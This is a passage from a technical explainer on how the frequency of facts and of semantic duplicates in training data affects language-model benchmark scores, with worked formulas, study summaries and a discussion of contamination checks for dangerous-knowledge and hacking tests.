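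On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25 percent at about 10 relevant documents to more than 55 percent at about 10,000. A log-linear formula describes this kind of relation:

A(n) = a + b × log₁₀ n

Here A is accuracy, n is the number of relevant documents, and b is the gain from multiplying that number by ten. If we take the second figure as exactly 55, accuracy rose by 30 points over three factors of ten, so b is 10 and a is 15. The formula then gives 35 percent at 100 documents and 45 percent at 1,000. Doubling the count adds only about 3 points, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000, so an evaluator who gets the order of magnitude right has most of the useful information.

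The straight line can't continue forever, because it would reach 100 percent at about 300 million documents and keep rising. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead, which flattens at both ends. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

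quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), P is the number of parameters (in billions, the unit that makes the coefficients work) and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public catalogue. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives about 0.18 for a topic with 100 works, 0.35 for one with 10,000 and 0.57 for one with a million. At its steepest, a tenfold increase in S adds about 0.115. That is close to the 10 points for BLOOM, although the two studies measure different things.

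The coefficients also show why a count is of little use without the model's size. By this fit, making a model ten times larger improves its references as much as multiplying the literature on the topic by about 1,600. Size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variation in quality, with size alone accounting for 42 percentage points. Models of the same size with different training could differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

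Even very large models do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. But across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with frequency, because it answered nearly every question correctly on most topics. Frequency predicts recall best for questions that are neither very easy nor far too hard for the model.

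### Popularity as a substitute

When nobody outside the developer can search the training data, a researcher can use the popularity of a question's subject as a proxy for how often it appears there. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA for this purpose, with about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They generated the questions from Wikidata and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. This takes much less work than linking entities in a corpus, and it works for models like GPT-3 whose corpus is secret.

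Models did better on popular subjects for almost every type of relation. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views was about 0.1 for the weakest model and 0.4 for the strongest. Even at 0.4, popularity accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation between individual answers. The curve for BLOOM looks much tidier because each point averages hundreds of questions. A count can therefore predict a model's score on a large group of questions fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will recall a particular fact.

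Larger models gained mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16 percent for one with 20 billion and 19 percent for the strongest GPT-3 model. Kandpal and colleagues found steadier but slow gains from size on rare facts. Based on a line fitted to BLOOM models from 2022, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on the rare Natural Questions. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so the estimate is best read as a sign of how slow the gains were.

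*LMEnt* can directly compare page views with counts because its training text is fully annotated. Of five possible predictors of accuracy on PopQA, the number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer correlated most strongly. The other four were page views for the subject, page views for the answer, and counts of each entity alone. The same pattern held for Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which were trained on much more than Wikipedia. This makes sense, since a celebrity's page may attract millions of readers even if hardly any text mentions where the celebrity went to school.

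Other substitutes are even cruder. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) uses the general frequency of a country's name in web pages, Wikipedia and news, and other researchers try to estimate frequency from a model's internals. Popularity also doesn't guarantee recall. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B were both less accurate on obscure entities than on popular ones, but even for the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly.

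Counting in a proxy corpus may be a better option. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their counts in five different corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is common in one large collection of English text is usually common in another. This supports using an open corpus to rank facts when the pretraining corpus is secret, but not transferring the counts themselves, which depend on the size of each corpus.

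### Verified answers in NanoKnow

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, replaced co-occurrence with a check that each document answers the question. They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. For each question, they used a search engine to retrieve the 100 best-matching documents out of 97 million, kept those containing the answer string, and used a language model to check the surrounding text and rule out coincidental matches. In Natural Questions, 73.9 percent of questions had a document with the answer string, and 66.2 percent still had one after the language model's check.

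They then grouped the questions by number of verified documents, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). Accuracy more than doubled from the rarest group to the most frequent on both Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading test that the models had to answer without its passages. Since the search stops at 100 documents, a question with 100 matching documents and one with 100,000 would fall into the same group. The study can therefore show that accuracy rises with the count, but not how steeply it rises at high counts.

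The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lacked the capacity to memorise answers. But the models answered only 2 to 3 percent of the Natural Questions correctly even when given the answer, so they may have been unable to do the task at all, and their result is weak evidence about memory.

For larger models, supplying a relevant passage raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between rare and frequent answers, especially on SQuAD. With a passage from FineWeb-Edu, one 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 20 to 47 percent on the Natural Questions items with verified answers. We would expect this if the rare questions were hard mainly because the model didn't remember the answers. A low count is therefore a weak reason to expect a model that can search the web to fail.

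When Gu and colleagues found no supporting document for a question, the same model answered correctly from memory only 0.8 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 1.5 percent on SQuAD. When they did find one, it was right 20 and 11 percent of the time, respectively. For trivia, at least, a small model seldom produces a correct answer that a careful search can't find in its training data.

### The same pattern with images

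The relation also holds for models that work with images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that either match images to captions or generate images from text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", appeared in both an image and its caption in the training data. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count.

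They also checked whether common concepts did better only because the training data contained near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million of 200 million training examples that were most similar to the tests, then tested a model trained on the rest. Its performance dropped substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on only synthetic images and captions.

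### Other differences between common and rare facts

Something other than frequency may explain why models recall frequent facts better. Facts that appear often may also be easier, have been on the web longer, or come with better explanations. A model would then do better on them even if the number of copies made no difference.

Kandpal and colleagues used human accuracy on Natural Questions to test whether questions with few relevant documents are harder. Five people had answered each question after reading a relevant page, so the researchers compared one person's answer with the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models were least accurate on them. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend as people when given the right paragraph. These questions are therefore not harder to understand, but their answers could still be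 harder to memorise, for instance because they contain unusual names.

NanoKnow's results suggest that some difference in difficulty remains. Given SQuAD's original passages, the 1.9-billion-parameter model gave an exactly matching answer to 67 percent of the questions whose answers had been found in the training data, and to 55 percent of the others. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that remembered knowledge helps even when the answer is in the passage. But a long or oddly worded answer is less likely to match either a string in the corpus or the model's output. When a language model judged the answers more leniently, the gap shrank from 12 points to 5, so the wording of the answers probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

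A famous subject doesn't seem to help much unless the training text connects it to the answer. Common entities tend to appear together often, so Kandpal and colleagues looked separately at questions whose subject and answer co-occur in fewer than five documents. Among these, neither the subject's own count nor the answer's predicted accuracy.

Guessing has the opposite effect, raising accuracy on rare facts and so flattening the curve. In PopQA, models did well on questions about countries regardless of popularity, probably because a person's or place's name often gives the country away. They could also name the most common answer, such as red for a colour. An evaluator who sees a correct answer to a low-count question should check whether it could be guessed in these ways before concluding that the model reached it by reasoning.

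Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment provides the best evidence that the documents themselves matter. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered web corpus. Then they chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

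Because the questions are the same in both runs, their difficulty, age and wording can't explain the fall. But the deletion removed about 30 percent of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. A comparison group of questions whose documents weren't deleted would have shown how much of the fall came from the smaller corpus and shorter training. The experiment also compares only all of the documents with none, so it can't confirm that going from 100 to 1,000 documents adds 10 points, which would require experiments that set the count directly.

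The quality and timing of the text are harder to separate from its quantity. In *LMEnt*, among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, the ones the model got right had a larger share of training steps that mentioned both entities by name, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Facts with ten or fewer showed no such difference. The model also forgot some very frequent facts and learned some rare ones during training. It learned the most in the final stretch. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns. None of these correlational studies separates a fact's frequency from how long it has been on the web.

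The evidence indicates that relevant documents in the training data cause much of a model's recall of common facts, and that counts of those documents predict average accuracy across many models and tests. How much each additional document helps is much less certain, because the slopes come from comparing different facts.

### Dangerous-knowledge tests

None of these studies counted entities or facts for WMDP or any other test of dangerous knowledge, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a count. The closest evidence comes from trivia and scholarly references, and those curves may not apply to tests of dangerous knowledge.

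Many scientific answers are harder to count than trivia answers because they have no Wikidata entry, while trivia answers are usually people, places or works that do. In the boiling question, "90 °C" has no entry to link it to "194 °F" or "ninety degrees Celsius", and the number appears in many unrelated passages. A researcher would need to check the context of each match, as in NanoKnow, or look for a sentence that states the fact, as in MAPLE.

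Multiple choice also flattens the relation between counts and scores. Suppose a model recalls a share R of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest. Its score is R + (1 − R)/4. If recall rises from 25 to 55 percent, as BLOOM's did on TriviaQA, the score rises only from about 44 to 66 percent. Models can often eliminate a wrong option without knowing the right one, which would flatten the relation further. A weak relation between counts and scores on WMDP could therefore come from the test's format, even if the model relied heavily on recall.

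## Finding the same task in different words

An exact-text search misses semantic duplicates such as the post about the kettle in the mountain hut, and counting entities doesn't help with a task like flattening a nested list, which has no names to count. Researchers look for semantic duplicates by using a program to find the training texts closest in meaning to a test item, then using a language model to check which ones contain the same task.

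### Retrieval and judging

The search relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher splits the corpus into chunks, because a single embedding for a whole book would blur its contents together, and embeds every chunk. The next step is to embed the test item and calculate its cosine similarity to each chunk:

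cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Sorting the chunks by similarity puts the likeliest duplicates at the top, but the ranking is imperfect. The scores below are invented.

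| Training text | Similarity to the boiling question | Semantic duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| "Roughly how hot is boiling water 3,000 metres above sea level?" | 0.92 | Yes |
| "At an altitude of 3,000 metres, air pressure is approximately which of these values?" | 0.85 | No |
| The exchange about the kettle in the hut | 0.64 | Yes |
| "The village sits at an altitude of 3,000 metres, and its ski lifts open in December." | 0.45 | No |

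A threshold of 0.8 includes the air pressure question and excludes the kettle text. Lowering it to 0.6 includes both. No threshold separates the duplicates from the rest, so the number of texts above a threshold isn't a count of duplicates.

Researchers therefore have a language model, called the judge, compare each of the top matches with the test item. Because the judge also makes mistakes, people label a sample of the same pairs to measure its true positive rate (the share of real duplicates it accepts) and its false positive rate (the share of non-duplicates it accepts).

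Some developers combine a similarity threshold with a judge. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, reports sending every pair that scores above 0.8 to a language model and then to human reviewers. This removes false matches, but it can't recover duplicates that score below the cut-off.

### Two early searches

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this pipeline with GPT-4 as the judge. They found that the best threshold varies by subject, even within MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many algebra questions that merely resembled each other.

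One study compared detectors on 200 pairs of MMLU questions in each of three subjects. Half the pairs were a question and its rewording, and half were random. A 10-gram search found none of the reworded questions. One embedding model did well on English rewordings but missed nearly all the Chinese translations. The pipeline with a judge scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and false alarms. This test probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because random pairs are much easier to reject than the near misses that a real search turns up.

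Yang and colleagues also showed that rewording a test doesn't stop a model from learning it. They trained Llama 2 13B on reworded MMLU questions for 16 passes, and its score on the original questions rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, training on reworded questions raised the same model's score from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. This is an extreme amount of exposure, since the models trained repeatedly on a reworded version of the entire test.

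HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. A search of existing datasets found rewordings of 18.9 percent of them in a 4 GB subset of the Stack, a corpus of openly licensed code, and of 12.8 percent in CodeAlpaca, a training dataset that an OpenAI model wrote. A developer can therefore contaminate a model by training it on model-written data, without copying a test from the web.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared programs directly instead of using embeddings. They slid a window over the code in the Pile and the Stack and scored each position by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They then passed the 500 best matches for each problem to a plagiarism detector, which compares program structure and ignores variable names. For each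 match, they kept the higher of the two scores.

For MBPP, a test of short Python exercises for beginners, 3.6 percent of the reference solutions had a perfect match in the Pile and 20.8 percent had one in the Stack. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71 percent of the problems with a perfect match there and 34 percent of the others. Exposure is a better explanation for this gap than difficulty, because the matched problems were not easier in general. Riddell and colleagues found that CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5 percent of the same problems, compared with 19.6 percent of the whole test.

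The search produced both false negatives and false positives. It looked for only one solution per problem, so it missed programs that solved the problem another way. It also gave a perfect score to a program that counts the numbers at or below zero in a list, although the reference solution counts those at or above zero.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of text, more than either earlier study. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 percent of its pretraining and mid-training data, leaving out the long documents. This took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. They sampled the mix that Olmo 3 trained on rather than the larger pool behind it, so the sample reflects how often the model saw a text in training, not how many distinct copies of it exist.

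For each item, they took the top 0.1 percent of matches by similarity from each of five datasets. A Gemini model judged whether the 100 closest of these, or a random 100, were duplicates, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it accepted. Similarity was a useful but unreliable guide. Almost no pairs below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 percent of pairs above 0.8.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches per dataset. Standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP ones. All the tested filters together removed only 10.9 percent and 0.6 percent, respectively.

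False positives can inflate an "at least one" figure. At a false positive rate of 4.5 percent, an item with no real duplicates would still have a 99 percent chance of at least one false match among 100 pairs, if the errors were independent. The recheck by the stronger model reduces this risk. Results for the single closest match are less affected. That match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of MBPP problems and 28 percent of CodeForces problems.

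The totals also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted a sample of the confirmed pairs by form:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |
| More general version of the problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Same problem in other words | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Same problem in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
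| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Less than a third of the duplicates restate the test problem. Most are closer to the pressure cooker example, which teaches the method through another problem. One MBPP exercise, for instance, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but practising on one before solving the other would hardly count as cheating. For CodeForces, the judge was instructed to accept even looser matches, where the problems only shared a key insight. The 76 percent is therefore better read as the share of problems for which the training data offers substantial help than as the share that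 leaked.

### Estimating how common duplicates are

In the random samples for MBPP, about 40 percent of the pairs were duplicates. These samples came from the top 0.1 percent of matches, so the estimated share of all training texts that are duplicates of a given item is

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

The estimate is conservative because it assumes that no text below the cut-off is a duplicate, but it may not hold for the pretraining data. The search compared each item with about 350 million texts, almost all from pretraining. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, a single beginner's exercise would have 140,000 duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues elsewhere mention tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item, but they probably count only those confirmed among the few hundred matches the judge read. The 40 percent also combines datasets of very different sizes, so the rate is safer to use for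 a small post-training dataset than for the whole corpus.

Judging errors could have pushed the 40 percent up or down. If π is the true share of duplicates among the judged pairs, the judge accepts some real duplicates and some false ones:

observed share = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives

π = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

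Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

For MBPP, the judge accepted 96.5 percent of the pairs that people had labelled as the same task in other words. It accepted 83.5 percent of those in which the training text covered a broader task. It wrongly accepted 5.5 percent of the pairs in which the training text covered only part of the task, and 4.5 percent of unrelated pairs. Taking the middle of each range, 90 percent for true positives and 5 percent for false positives, gives

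π = (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.41

If all the real duplicates were rewordings, π would be 0.38, and if they were all broader tasks, it would be 0.45. The overall rate stays close to 4 in 10,000 either way.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the search results as on the labelled pairs. It also assumes that those rates apply to the process that produced the 40 percent, although a second model may have removed some false positives. The error rates come from only about 80 labelled pairs, 20 of each kind, each judged ten times. A single unrelated pair misjudged nine times out of ten would account for the entire 4.5 percent. Putting 80 independent pairs into Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for π of roughly 33 to 48 percent.

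The correction matters much more when duplicates are rare. If the judge had accepted 6 percent of the pairs, π would be only about 1.2 percent, and most of the accepted pairs would be mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that missed most defects, points out that the correction breaks down when the judge reports no positives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable when the judge's true and false positive rates are close.

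Because duplicates are rare, the retrieval step is also worth keeping when the judge takes little compute. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate their judge on MBPP. On a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, it flagged 125 of 140 duplicates and 3 of 420 non-duplicates, so 98 percent of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on 10,000 texts containing only 4 duplicates, it would produce about 4 correct flags and 71 false ones.

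### When the search finds nothing

Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, a test that includes long murder mysteries. The closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none of those they read resembled a MuSR problem. This is fairly good evidence that the post-training data contains no duplicates, because they embedded all of it. The evidence is weaker for the pretraining data, of which they searched only 1 percent.

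Suppose the full pretraining data contains N duplicates of an item. Each has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of leaving out all of them is 0.99ᴺ. The largest N that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance falls to 5 percent:

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

A search that finds nothing in the sample is therefore compatible with as many as roughly 300 duplicates in the full data. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3 divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Likewise, if the search for duplicates detects only 83.5 percent of those in the sample, the limit rises to about 360. It rises further if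 duplicates cluster in a few sources, because a random sample can miss a whole cluster.

A single match suggests about 100 duplicates in the full data, but the 95 percent interval is still wide, from about 3 to 560.

Some results from a 1% sample can't be scaled up by multiplying by 100. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded 192 million educational web pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose predictably with sample size up to about 10 million pages, then rose much faster than that trend implied. In a corpus of AI-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that sample size. A trend fitted to small samples would therefore underestimate how similar the closest match in a full corpus is, especially if much of the corpus is synthetic.

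### Training on duplicates

A semantic duplicate may not teach a model as much as an exact copy. Kazdan and colleagues compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's weights. In stronger models, a document and its translation produced much more similar changes than two unrelated documents did. In weaker models, the similarity depended more on surface features such as language. How much a semantic duplicate should count in an exposure estimate may therefore depend on the model.

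Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3. They split each test in half, trained on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested the model on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples. They also trained models on the most similar texts in the corpus that were not duplicates, and included a control test from a related field. The table shows percent accuracy for some of their conditions.

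| Test and training data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
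| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. It couldn't have recalled answers to the unseen mysteries, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. Some of the gain came from Claude's reasoning, since a weaker teacher model produced scores about 4 to 5 points lower. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score to about 28 percent. On MBPP, the duplicates raised the unseen score by 7 points, but the scores before and after each have a standard error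 of 3.4 points, so the gain could be chance.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests. They conclude that duplication, rather than similarity of topic, drives the gains, because training on similar non-duplicates didn't help. For MuSR, this comparison is weak because the corpus contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. A fairer comparison would use new MuSR mysteries that duplicate no test item. The experiment's results suggest these would help a lot, because training on duplicates of some items improved performance on unseen items that they didn't duplicate.

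The evidence that the gains stay within one test is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24, so the test was too hard for the model to show much about improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three controls, and scores on it rose by 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The "unseen" items also weren't entirely new to the model, because Olmo 3's training data already contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic.

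### Training at an estimated natural rate

The experiments above trained almost entirely on duplicates, which are a tiny fraction of real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second group of experiments using their estimated rate of 4 in 10,000. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They then trained base versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on this dataset, on a clean one, and on one containing 500 exact copies, and compared the results.

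After ten passes, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was higher with semantic duplicates than with clean data: 62 against 51 percent for Olmo 3, 69 against 59 for Qwen3, and 75 against 63 for Qwen3.5. All three differences were statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain, because the contaminated and clean models were equally accurate halfway through training and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse. Exact copies helped the two Qwen models on the unseen mysteries about as much as semantic duplicates did, but barely helped Olmo 3.

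The rate is "natural" only for MBPP, a test of simple exercises that programmers write constantly; the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Training also made ten passes over four duplicates of each seen item, which adds up to 40 exposures per item. The experiment shows what could happen to a test whose duplicates were as common as MBPP's, but it doesn't show that real MuSR scores are inflated by 10 points.

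It does show that counting duplicates one item at a time can miss training data that raises scores. The count would be zero for the unseen mysteries, yet the model had gained about 10 points on them from duplicates of their neighbours. An evaluator should therefore also count training texts that contain the same kind of problem, even if they don't match any particular item.

### Searching for biology and hacking tasks

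To run the pipeline on WMDP's biology questions, an evaluator would first have to redefine what counts as a duplicate. Training data contains many exercises that look like the items in a programming test, but a biological fact may appear in one sentence of a long paper. The chunks would need to be short enough for that sentence to affect the embedding, and the query should probably combine the question with its correct answer. The judge would decide whether the passage supplies the answer, rather than whether it poses the same task.

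This search would be poorly suited to questions that models can answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering pretraining data, describes removing the questions that three language models could answer this way, which left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions. A model may not need the fact to answer the other 405, so a count of passages that state it would explain little about the score.

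The error rates from MBPP wouldn't carry over either. Biologists would have to label a new sample, including many passages that discuss the right subject without giving the answer. The judge might also refuse some pairs. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one model refused 0.6 percent of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7 percent of its chemistry questions. Refusals may be more common for explicit passages. Software that records a refusal as "not a duplicate" would undercount duplicates.

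Secrecy is a harder problem, because a file that pairs dangerous questions with the passages that answer them could be more harmful than the test itself. Evaluators already restrict access to some tests, including the full set of 107 tasks behind *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026). For tests like these, evaluators should run the search on their own machines, use a judge that doesn't send the text to an outside company, and publish only the counts.

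Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Players publish write-ups of their solutions, and some developers deliberately train hacking agents on them, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). Models have therefore probably seen such write-ups, but the effect on their scores is unclear. In *CTFusion* (2026), agents solved 14.4 percent of a set of challenges from 2017 to 2023 and 6.3 percent of those in live competitions. The older challenges may have been easier, and the study couldn't separate difficulty from contamination. By contrast, in *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, models did no better on the 85 challenges with official solutions online than on the 65 without, and tended to do worse.

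Neither study searched the training data, so a published solution shows only that exposure was possible. A search would need to break each challenge into steps, since a write-up of a different challenge may contain only one of them. The judge could then label which steps each passage covers, so that the evaluator can count passages for each step. The total could be high even if the training data never covers one of the steps, and an agent that can't work out that step fails the whole challenge.

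## Tracing procedures and reasoning

A page can teach a method without sharing any words or entities with the question that tests it. Suppose a test asks for the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11), which is (11 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 2. A student could learn the method from a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1, or from an exam question about the angle between a line and the horizontal axis. Searching for the test question's exact text would find neither page, and counting entity mentions wouldn't help because the question contains no named entities. A search for semantic duplicates might find some of these pages, but thousands of others could teach the same method in different notation.

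Researchers have tried to get around this by counting the terms in a problem, counting pairs of phrases that link problems to their answers, and estimating which training documents changed the model's answer.

### Methods with names

Counting is easiest when each version of a method has its own name. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People use the version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers on forums. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compares how often each shift appears in the C4 web corpus with how well GPT-4 decodes it. The three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2 percent with a shift of 2 and less than 3 percent with every other shift.

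Difficulty can't explain this, because anyone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2. But the counts don't predict the results exactly. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. C4 is only a proxy for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, which may contain fewer forum posts and more tutorials.

A frequency effect can also come from recalling answers rather than practising the method. GPT-4 was correct 33 percent of the time when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but was never correct when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Web pages often give a temperature in both units, so many of the answers may have been in GPT-4's training data.

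The gaps are much smaller in models trained to reason step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five of these tasks. A gap returned on harder versions of two tasks. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i". It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy but used far more tokens than for ordinary acronyms, so accuracy close to 100 percent can hide a frequency effect.

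### Counting the numbers in a problem

Most methods have no name to search for, but a researcher can count how often terms from the problems they solve appear in the pretraining data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, even if 24 is more common than 23 in its training data.

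They tested three models trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters. For multiplication and addition, they combined 100 first numbers, all below 100, with second numbers from 1 to 50. The prompt usually included a few solved examples. They counted how often each first number appears in the Pile, calculated the model's accuracy on all the problems that start with that number, and compared the extremes:

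Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

They also gave the models conversions between units of time, for which they counted how often the number appears within five words of the unit. These are some of the results for GPT-J-6B:

| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Gap Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
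| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The multiplication gap probably overstates the effect of frequency. Each extreme group contains only about ten first numbers, and the most frequent ones likely include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that some confounders may remain. Comparing 23 with 24 is fairer because they are nearly the same size, and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between them.

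Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model has hardly seen a number. It also doesn't count multiplications, and most appearances of "24" are probably in dates, prices and opening hours. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers shows how unevenly the model applies a method, but not how often the training data demonstrated it.

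A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and GPT-J-6B may have learned that rule. But a model that gets everything right can't show a gap, however it gets its answers. Razeghi and colleagues therefore treat a small gap as necessary but not sufficient for a claim of reasoning.

### Shortcuts in comparing countries

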